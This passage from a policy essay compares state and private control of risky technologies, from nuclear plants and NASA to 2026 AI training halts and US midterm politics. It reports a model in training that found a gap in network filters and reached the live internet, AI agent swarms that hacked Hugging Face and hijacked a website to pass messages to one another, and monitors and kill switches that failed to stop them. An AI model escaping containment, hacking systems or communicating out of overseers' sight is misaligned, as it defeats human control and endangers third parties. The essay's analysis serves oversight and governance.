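### What happened when reactors changed hands

Nuclear power provides a test with higher stakes. From the late 1990s, many American states stopped setting electricity prices and left them to the market. About half of the country's commercial reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent power producers, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

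Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that were not. This method removes the effects of nationwide trends and of any lasting difference between the two groups. She found that safety improved after the sales, with fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for workers. The sold reactors also produced more electricity.

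Most of the sellers were private companies too, so this was not a comparison of state and private ownership. The sales changed the owners' incentives. A regulated utility could usually recover its costs through the prices it was allowed to charge, so it had less to lose from a long shutdown. The new owners made money only while a reactor was running, and a safety incident could shut it down for months.

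In a London School of Economics blog post, Hausman (2014) stressed that this incentive depends on a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. She also warned that an owner might skip repairs at a plant that was about to close. Her estimates are imprecise because reactor accidents are rare, and nobody can directly measure the most important risk, a catastrophe.

Later work weakened the finding. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as errors in this research's data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply in the same journal. The evidence gives little reason to think that the profit motive made reactors more dangerous, but is too weak to show that it made them safer.

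A state-owned AI project would have incentives more like those of the regulated utilities. Taxpayers would pay for its computers whether or not they were in use, so managers would lose less from a halt. That would give them less reason to prevent incidents that could force a halt, but it would also make it easier for them to halt after an incident. A private AI developer has the same reason to prevent incidents as the new reactor owners only if somebody can force it to stop or if incidents drive customers away.

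Governments can also change operators' incentives without privatising them. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites research on Indian states that moved their coal power stations into separate companies, which the states still owned but which managed themselves. Forced outages fell by 25 per cent, and the stations were available to generate power 10 per cent more of the time. These figures measure reliability rather than safety, but they suggest that the way a government organises the plants it owns can affect how well they run.

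A government may also make a technology safer by regulating it without owning it. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) finds that American reactors had fewer reportable safety events if their reviews for an operating licence had taken longer, and this held after many statistical checks. The reviewers may have found faults, or the owners may have used the extra time to train their staff. This gives some support to outside testing of private AI models, like the 30-day tests that American laboratories can now volunteer for, although reactor reviews took years and were compulsory.

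### A regulator that also promoted the technology

State ownership becomes more dangerous when the agency promoting a technology also decides whether it is safe. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the country's nuclear weapons programme in 1947. From 1954 it also had to encourage companies to build nuclear power stations while regulating their safety. AEC officials who publicised a serious danger would therefore have helped opponents of the industry they were supposed to promote.

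In the mid-1960s, scientists working for the US Atomic Energy Commission updated an earlier study of reactor accidents and estimated that the worst case could kill 45,000 people. The commission did not release their work until 1973.

Congress split the AEC the following year. One new agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over the development of nuclear power, and another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), became the safety regulator (Rothwell 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*). The NRC licensed new plants more slowly in the late 1970s, but Rothwell attributes this to a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, so the split was not the only reason for greater caution.

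Government-owned TVA ran Browns Ferry and a private company ran Three Mile Island, so both kinds of owner have had serious accidents. In 1985 TVA shut all five of its working reactors because of safety problems, and none of them ran again until 1988. That was a remarkably long halt without a recent disaster. But TVA had let the problems build up, and it had to satisfy an independent regulator before it could restart the reactors.

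The 1974 reform left out the factories that made nuclear weapons. The agency that needed the weapons kept the factories and continued to judge their safety itself. One of them, Rocky Flats, near Denver, had made the plutonium cores of nuclear bombs since 1952. A fire there in 1957 released plutonium into the air, and officials told the public very little about it. After another large fire in 1969, independent scientists tested the soil outside the plant and found plutonium, much of which had leaked from drums of waste.

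In June 1989 the FBI raided the plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell, the company that ran it for the government, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine. Prosecutors charged no individuals at either the company or the Department of Energy.

For most of that time, people in Denver could not have punished anyone at the polls, because they did not know what had happened. When the facts came out, the contractor took the legal blame, much as the blame-shifting view predicts. An AI project with military uses would probably resemble Rocky Flats more than a civilian power station, since contractors would do much of the work in secret. A separate safety agency would help little unless it also had authority over the secret work.

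### NASA's schedules and its long groundings

NASA, the US space agency, launched its space shuttles on live television, so secrecy cannot explain what went wrong there. It could not have hidden a failure, and on the caution view it should therefore have been very careful. But on 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket joint, and hot gas had escaped through it.

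The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised NASA not to launch in such cold weather. NASA managers objected, and the company's managers then overruled the engineers. A presidential commission found that NASA's plan to reach 24 flights a year, up from nine in 1985, had put the whole programme under strain.

Some people suspected that the White House wanted Challenger in orbit for President Reagan's State of the Union address, due that evening. Everyone with a key role in the decision to launch denied under oath that there was any outside pressure. If they were telling the truth, the pressure came from NASA's own promises about its schedule, and it had an effect without politicians having to intervene.

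On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for photographs of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. NASA was trying to finish a major stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and some managers had a screensaver that counted down to that date. Investigators thought the deadline had begun to influence managers' decisions.

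NASA had already seen gas damage the seals and foam hit the shuttle on earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the *normalisation of deviance*, meaning that people come to accept a known fault because nothing terrible has happened yet. An AI project could do the same if several models tried to deceive their testers and none caused harm.

NASA became extremely cautious after each shuttle disaster. It did not launch another shuttle for 32 months after Challenger or for almost 30 months after Columbia. A private company could hardly have survived so long without income from flights, but Congress kept paying NASA's staff. SpaceX, a private company, lost Falcon 9 rockets in June 2015 and September 2016 and launched again within six months each time. Those rockets carried no people, so SpaceX could accept more risk on its next flight than NASA could.

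The dates of the shuttle groundings give little support to the idea that elections explain them. NASA ended the first on 29 September 1988, 40 days before a presidential election in which the sitting vice-president, George H. W. Bush, was running. A second disaster would have badly embarrassed his campaign, and waiting six more weeks would have made little difference to the programme. Presumably NASA's engineers had earned enough confidence by then that nobody insisted on a delay.

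### OpenAI's halts in 2026

In 2026, before any disaster had occurred, the private AI company OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the pause followed a security incident involving another AI company, Hugging Face, and early signs that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold at the time of publication.

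OpenAI reported that its stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. If monitors raised an alarm about a serious breach, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

The second halt began on 20 September. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that a model in training, which was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web, found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot service. Monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours afterwards, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Forkast and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped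 containment* (2026) both report that the system that should have stopped the run automatically had failed. The run therefore seems to have continued for about five times as long as OpenAI's 30-minute rule allowed.

OpenAI stopped that run and later halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It admitted in its incident report, quoted by Prokerala, that its argument for the system's safety had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. It said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system with further simulated attacks.

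The work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, when it said it had tightened security and barred internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

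Companies worry about blame too. A week before the September incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the greater focus on safety would be costly but worthwhile, because it would maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a serious accident could have frightened investors.

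But investors can also push a company to keep going. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which was preparing its own share sale, said in August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its stated safeguards. A company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up, which may be why OpenAI has since asked for rules that apply to everyone. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September halt, argued that developers should have to document their safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards.

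### Would a state have paused sooner or for longer?

The September halt began 44 days before the US midterm elections. If the government had owned OpenAI, the officials in charge would have had a good electoral reason to stop. A model that could reach the internet might have attacked a hospital or a bank within days, well before the vote, and they alone would have been responsible. The caution view is most convincing for this type of danger.

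Officials would also have had a reason to keep the incident secret. OpenAI's report was in the news within a week, but a government might have classified it. Secrecy could make a pause easier, because opponents cannot criticise a halt they don't know about. It would also make continuing easier, because voters who never heard of the first breach could not accuse the government of ignoring a warning. The decision would depend largely on whether officials expected the secret to last.

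The record of public operators gives little reason to expect that a state-owned project would pause earlier than a private one. NASA flew with faults it knew about and stopped only after people had died, while OpenAI stopped after a breach that had apparently hurt nobody. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NASA, because an 11-day halt is much easier to accept than a delay to a national space programme. NASA also postponed many individual launches for safety reasons, including Challenger's.

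A state would probably pause for longer than a private company after a disaster that everyone had seen. It can pay its staff through years of inactivity, and elected politicians would want an inquiry to finish before they took the risk again. What it would do after a near miss is much less clear. The difference between OpenAI's 11-day pause and NASA's 32-month pause is weak evidence about the effect of ownership, because OpenAI needed to close a gap in a network, whereas NASA had to redesign a rocket. TVA's three-year shutdown shows that a public operator can stop for years without a disaster, but perhaps only when an outside regulator has to approve the restart.

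### Safety features for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) offers the most detailed plan for building such restraint into a state project. She interviewed experts on AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether the US government should centralise AI development, but notes one advantage of a single project, that it could set one standard for pausing without the risk of a less careful American company overtaking it.

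Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would first define capabilities so dangerous that work must stop until the project can control them. One example might be the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Staff would have to report warning signs well before a model reached that point. She admits that researchers do not yet know how to set all of these limits or test for them reliably, but argues that the project should pause if they cannot learn in time.

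Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run by contacting a designated colleague, who would carry out the order. That colleague would have no dealings with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it in writing to the project's compliance and risk teams. A longer pause would need approval from more senior people, and the board would make the final decision. Similarly, any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line.

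This arrangement could let a saboteur stop the project by pretending to be worried. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that requiring senior approval after the first hour would limit the damage. Letting staff only request a pause instead would be too slow if a model became dangerous within minutes.

Even if nobody raised an alarm, the project would have to stop at checkpoints, such as before training began, before staff could use a finished model, and before the model gained access to new systems. At each one, the technical team would have to present a *safety case*, an evidence-backed argument that the next step was acceptably safe. A civilian board of technical experts would vote on it, and work could continue only if a supermajority approved. Congress would give the board its authority by law. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks pauses are likely because she expects that very advanced models will become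 possible to train before anyone can make a convincing safety case for them.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting staff who disagree with a safety decision take their case to a panel, as they can at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). There, three reviewers, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, examine a technical objection. An employee could stay anonymous by sending a representative, and could appeal against the result. Existing legal protection may not be enough. Nobody has tested whether it covers people who use such channels, and to be protected, contractors have to report a "substantial and specific danger", which would be hard to prove for a model that had not yet caused harm. Hastings-Woodhouse would consider protecting anyone who reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely.

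Some of these features would work even if the project's leaders had no fear of voters, and others would depend heavily on that fear.

| Feature | Does it depend on leaders fearing blame? |
|---|---|
| Staff can halt a training run | Not at first, but keeping it halted needs senior support |
| The board must approve each stage | No, if its members are independent, because work stays halted without their votes |
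| Work stops when a model reaches a danger threshold | Partly, because leaders could weaken the tests or the threshold |
| The president can order a halt | Yes, unless the president has another reason to stop |
| A panel rules on staff objections | No, if leaders have to follow its ruling |
| Whistleblowers can warn Congress | Yes, because the warning works mainly by exposing leaders to blame |

The features that do not depend on fear share a weakness, because leaders may choose the people who operate them. A president who wanted a release before an election could appoint a compliant board or leave seats empty, though empty seats would make a supermajority harder to reach if the law counted them in the total. Long fixed terms and confirmation by Congress would make the board harder to control. Fear of blame could also help, since voters would be more suspicious of a president who had dismissed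 the safety experts shortly before an accident.

Safety also depends on who can stop the project and who can let it continue. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies with the US president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, and warns against giving one person so much responsibility. Nationalising a laboratory might only move that responsibility from a chief executive to a president. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, a single worried engineer could stop a training run, but nobody, including the president, could approve the next stage alone.

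## What US politicians did about AI before the 2026 midterms

Warnings about AI reached national politics in September 2026, less than two months before the US midterm elections of 3 November. Voters would elect the whole House of Representatives, a third of the Senate and most state governors. President Trump was not on the ballot, but his party could lose control of Congress.

The alarm began with security incidents at AI companies. In July a swarm of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. On 4 September Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had also hijacked a German website in May to leave messages for one another. OpenAI officials had reportedly known for weeks and had not disclosed it. Congress paid little attention at first (Irwin 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns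 mount*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but the Senate was in recess until 14 September.

On 9 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. His post spread widely, and public attention to the risk surged over the following days, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). In NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, Huo (2026) named Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face attack as the two events that had caught the public's attention.

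Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower AI development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him, and that all three wanted more government oversight. Apparently nobody had died in any of the incidents, so voters had frightening warnings but no disaster to react to.

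### Trump's answer

Trump told reporters on 13 September that he did not want to fall behind China. The next day, 50 days before the midterms, he wrote on social media that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also said that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

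Trump accused Democrats of stoking alarm about AI, asked why chief executives would want rules that could bankrupt them, and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that he said pleased only China. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he grouped the warnings with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. That afternoon he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an interview in front of thousands of technology executives and investors, and assured the audience that the robots would not take over.

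Hood and his co-authors expected officials in a scandal to begin by denying that there is a problem, and these posts partly fit that pattern. But a leader who was mainly trying to avoid blame would hardly have called himself the only safeguard. If a serious accident had followed, opponents could have quoted that claim in their advertisements. President Ford took a similar risk when he made himself the public face of the swine flu programme.

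His officials reportedly disagreed with one another. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), relaying an article in The Atlantic, says that the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, seemed open to regulation, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted the government to stay out of the way. The report does not show that any of them changed a decision, and the president's public position stayed the same.

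Vice-President JD Vance took a softer line than Trump. He said that if companies were building Frankenstein, they should stop rather than come to the government for regulation. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, similarly told Amodei and Altman to slow down if their models scared them, and not to pretend they needed anybody's permission. He suspected their warnings might be an "election-season psyop". Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), who quote both men in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, suggest that Vance was protecting himself from attack ads in 2028.

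These replies were an easy way for the White House to prepare for an accident. If one happened, Vance and Sacks could say they had told the companies to stop. If the companies slowed down and China caught up, that would also have been the companies' choice. The replies fit the blame-shifting view better than anything else politicians did that autumn.

### Republicans who had to win votes

Several Republicans in close races did not follow the president. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, wrote on the day of the "HOAX" posts that the country must slow AI development so that the government could catch up with stricter safeguards. He also wanted a one-year moratorium on new data centres in Michigan. His Democratic opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, still used Trump's statements against Rogers, telling voters that he would put the president's wishes ahead of theirs, according to ABC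 News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026).

El-Sayed's attack helps explain why a Republican would want some distance from Trump. Trump was not on the ballot, so voters who disliked his position could vote against Rogers instead.

Other Republicans moved less. Senator Susan Collins of Maine called for a balance between AI's promise and its risks. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to make data centres pay for their own utilities, which concerned household bills more than dangerous models. In Texas, Senate candidate Ken Paxton campaigned on his lawsuits against social media companies and on limiting what chatbots could say to children, but he took no position on the risks the AI companies had described.

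Hashim and colleagues report that a Trump-funded campaign group in Colorado attacked a Democrat for supporting data centres. Trump had written in August that places that opposed data centres wanted to be "backwards and poor". His political operation either knew that his position was unpopular there or used whatever worked in that district.

### The Democratic response

Democrats saw AI as a political opportunity. Senator Jon Ossoff, who was seeking re-election in Georgia, told a rally that a capable president would send inspectors into AI laboratories, demand a law from Congress and pursue a treaty. El-Sayed wanted to halt frontier research altogether. Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, also up for re-election, called for federal rules with independent oversight. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona planned a bill to make AI companies pay into a fund for workers. Most of the Democrats who rushed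 to respond were possible 2028 presidential candidates (Colvin, 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*).

The most concrete step came from Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based. On 18 September he signed an order telling a state agency to study four changes to California's AI laws. The changes would:

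- place independent inspectors inside the laboratories of large developers
- have independent organisations verify the companies' safety documents
- require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- make companies report incidents in which they lose control of a model

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) required the agency to send its recommendations to Newsom by 16 November, 13 days after the election. It also set deadlines for carrying out an existing law on independent inspections, but these fall in May and December 2027, after Newsom's last term ends in January. On 23 September 2026, Newsom named the experts who would advise the agency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

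So Newsom could show concern before the vote, while the order imposed no new duty on any AI company until later. The timing may not have been political, since two months is quick for a government study. But in 2024 he had vetoed a bill that contained a kill switch, which would have made him easy to blame if a model had escaped its developer's control that autumn. His order revived parts of that bill, as Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

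Newsom also used the order's preamble to blame the lack of federal action on "a failure of leadership by the President and Congressional leaders". Shapiro likewise said the problem needed national and international leadership. Both were right that a state has limited power over a global technology, but saying so also protected them from blame if their own measures failed.

Candidates in many local races hardly mentioned frontier AI. At a rally in a competitive New York district, the crowd cheered when the Democratic candidate, Cait Conley, promised to ban data centres, but Colvin heard no direct mention of AI or its dangers. Some candidates feared that what happened to Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had championed an AI safety bill, would happen to them. AI companies spent millions of dollars against him, and he lost his congressional primary that summer. One industry network,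 Leading the Future, launched in 2025 with about $100 million in announced backing, and its groups supported candidates from both parties.

Weaver's argument would predict this silence, because the companies that a safety law would hurt could punish its sponsor immediately. For a candidate in a cheap local race, the companies' money was probably a clearer threat than an accident that might happen years later.

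### Did being on the ballot make a difference?

| Politician | On the ballot in November 2026? | Position before the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, Republican president | No | Called the danger a hoax and opposed new rules |
| Vance, Republican vice-president | No | Told worried companies to stop by themselves |
| Rogers, Republican Senate candidate | Yes | Wanted slower AI development and a data-centre moratorium |
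| Collins, Republican senator | Yes | Wanted a balance between promise and risk |
| Paxton, Republican Senate candidate | Yes | Wanted limits on chatbots for children, silent on frontier risks |
| El-Sayed, Democratic Senate candidate | Yes | Wanted to halt frontier research |
| Ossoff, Democratic senator | Yes | Wanted inspectors, a federal law and a treaty |
| Shapiro, Democratic governor | Yes | Wanted federal rules and independent oversight |
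| Newsom, Democratic governor | No | Ordered a study of stricter state laws |
| Kelly, Democratic senator | No | Wanted AI companies to pay into a fund for workers |

These Republicans were more cautious if they faced voters than the two who did not. The Democrats showed no such difference, perhaps because those not on the ballot were thinking about the 2028 election. This partly supports the view that elections make politicians more cautious, but journalists wrote about these politicians because they stood out, and hundreds of other candidates may have said nothing about AI.

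Governors are a better comparison for a leader in charge of an AI project, because they already hold executive power and voters can judge them for using it. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Shapiro both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, saw this as a sign of growing public resistance, though he admitted he had not seen the governors' private polls. Shapiro won and Abbott lost, but two races with many other issues can't show whether the governors' shift on data centres affected the results.

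Caution was also easy for candidates. Rogers could call for a slowdown without cancelling a training run, laying anyone off or explaining to the armed forces why a model was late. A minister in charge of a state-owned project who wanted to slow it down would have to do all three. The candidates' statements are therefore good evidence of what they thought voters wanted, but much weaker evidence of what they would have done in charge of a laboratory.

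### What voters said about AI

Most Americans wanted more care well before September. In a May survey for Fox News, 77 per cent of registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and most put protecting the public ahead of innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In October, 64 per cent of Americans told the AP-NORC Center that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that most voters thought neither Trump's administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough (Political Wire, 2026, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*).

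*Trump and AI* (2026) is a one-page summary of an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. Safety was the top priority in AI for 76 per cent of them, and innovation for 12 per cent. Even among Republicans, the split was 73 to 18. The summary doesn't name the pollster, so it deserves less trust than the others, but its result is in the same direction as theirs.

People can say in a survey that they prefer safety to innovation without giving anything up, so such answers don't show that AI decided many votes. In September AI ranked 22nd among voters' most important issues, about level with crime, according to figures from the pollster David Shor cited by Hashim and colleagues. After the election, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan of Cygnal told a *Newsweek* panel that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent.

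An NBC exit poll, on the other hand, reportedly found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a major factor. Both results may be right, because a voter can have several major factors but only one main reason. Somebody who voted chiefly because of prices, but also disliked the data centre that had raised local electricity bills, could belong to both the 56 per cent and the 99 per cent whose main reason was something other than AI. The NBC question also apparently combined AI with data centres, which many people had more immediate reasons to oppose.

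Local votes on data centres were much clearer. Opponents of development won 40 of the 41 ballot measures counted by Ballotpedia, an election reference site. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of data centres and other developments. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

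These measures were presumably on the ballot where people were already fighting over a data centre, so the results overstate national opposition. But in a national survey of 1,000 people in September, 65 per cent said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community and 11 per cent said they would support one, according to UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026). Their reasons included water and energy use, land, utility bills and a general distrust of the industry. Bores thought that people were putting all their worries about AI into the fight against data centres because it was their first chance to vote on AI. If he is right, voters would raise concerns about a state-owned project's data centres with leaders long before they raised any about its models.

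Neither party gained much of an advantage from this. A New York Times/Siena poll reportedly gave Republicans a small edge on AI. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), from a Democratic-leaning polling project, found a small advantage for Democrats in early October. Many Navigator respondents trusted neither party or were not sure, so a slightly different question or sample could put either party ahead.

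Trump's own ratings on AI were poor throughout.

| Poll | Approved of his handling of AI | Disapproved |
|---|---|---|
| Puck, July | 30% | 47% |
| UMass, published 14 September | 23% | 57% |
| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | 19% | 52% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, November | 26% | 56% |

The July figures are from Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), and the November figures are from EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*. The pollsters surveyed different groups and worded their questions differently (UMass asked whether Trump had handled AI well or poorly), so small changes in the table don't show that opinion shifted. Still, UMass published its results on the day of the "HOAX" posts, too early for the posts to have affected the answers, and the November numbers are almost the same. Dismissing the danger does not seem to have lost Trump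 many supporters who had not already made up their minds.

Opinion of AI itself even improved, so a leader would have been wrong to expect public fear to keep rising until polling day. Navigator found that 46 per cent of Americans viewed AI favourably in early October and 45 per cent unfavourably, compared with 42 and 51 per cent a month earlier.

### Why the president did not become more cautious

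The simplest explanation is that Trump could not stand again, and leaders in their final term tend to take more risks. But the week before his posts, he had met Altman at a Republican convention devoted to the midterms, so he was not ignoring the election. He may have thought that voters cared too little about AI for his position to matter. The 22nd-place ranking and the 1 per cent figure suggest that this was largely true.

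Trump also had a lot to lose from a slowdown. Basu argues that he saw the AI boom as his own, with its rising share prices, new data centres and power stations, and lead over China. Share prices slipped on the morning of 14 September as investors considered that construction might slow. Voters with pensions in the stock market could have noticed a slowdown within days.

The argument about China is harder to assess. Trump expected people to blame a president who let China catch up. But in a poll cited by Hashim and colleagues, 60 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI down to make it safe even if China got ahead. Either Trump overestimated how much voters would blame him for falling behind, or he was thinking about how they might feel after China had released a better model.

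Trump may also not have believed the warnings, and so not have feared blame for a disaster. He had opposed AI regulation since he returned to office in 2025, when he revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight. The midterms therefore can't have created his position, and could at most have made him state it more loudly.

His behaviour only partly fits the risk-taking view. Democrats were ahead in the polls for Congress, so his party had a reason to gamble, but he defended his existing policy and launched no new AI venture that might have rescued the party. That looks more like a leader who fears blame for falling behind, or who dislikes giving in to critics, than one gambling for resurrection.

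### After the election

Republicans lost the midterms. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), based on an Associated Press survey of voters in all 50 states, describes an electorate exhausted and exasperated by Trump. AI was at most a small part of that. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026), published a few days before the vote, describes how Democrats were turning anxiety about AI into a theme for the next presidential campaign.

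The White House did not change course in the two weeks after the vote. On 18 November EconoTimes still described Trump as favouring limited regulation, voluntary safeguards and self-policing by companies. This is some evidence against the idea that he privately wanted to regulate but feared to say so during the campaign, as Lyndon Johnson postponed his decision on Vietnam. But two weeks is a short time, and the defeat may still have an effect in 2027.

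Members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI by 4 December, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would let the government block a dangerous model. If one passed, officials would find it harder to say that safety was up to the companies, because voters could ask why officials had not blocked a model that later did harm.

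### What would have been different under public ownership

The US government owned no frontier AI project in 2026. It was deciding how far to regulate private companies, and OpenAI itself made the decision to halt its most advanced training on 20 September. Politicians could therefore take almost any position without having to start or stop anything.

If the government had owned the project, the White House would have lost its most convenient answer, which was to put the responsibility on private companies. Vance could tell companies to stop if they were afraid of what they were building, but saying the same about a government laboratory would have meant telling his own administration to stop. Sacks could not have accused the laboratory's director of seeking favourable regulation. After an incident like the Hugging Face attack, reporters would have asked the president why his agents had hacked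 a company, and "hoax" would have been a much weaker reply.

But if the project had been state-owned, the public might never have heard the warnings. Amodei could publish his essay because he ran a private company, and Coxon could resign and post his reasons on the same day. The president could fire the head of a state laboratory, and its researchers might face prosecution for describing a classified incident. Many of the politicians who asked for a slowdown that September did so only after Amodei and other insiders had said publicly that they were frightened.

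Trump might also have been more attached to a project his government owned. He already treated private companies' data centres and share prices as achievements of his presidency, and he might have resisted efforts to slow a national laboratory even more strongly.
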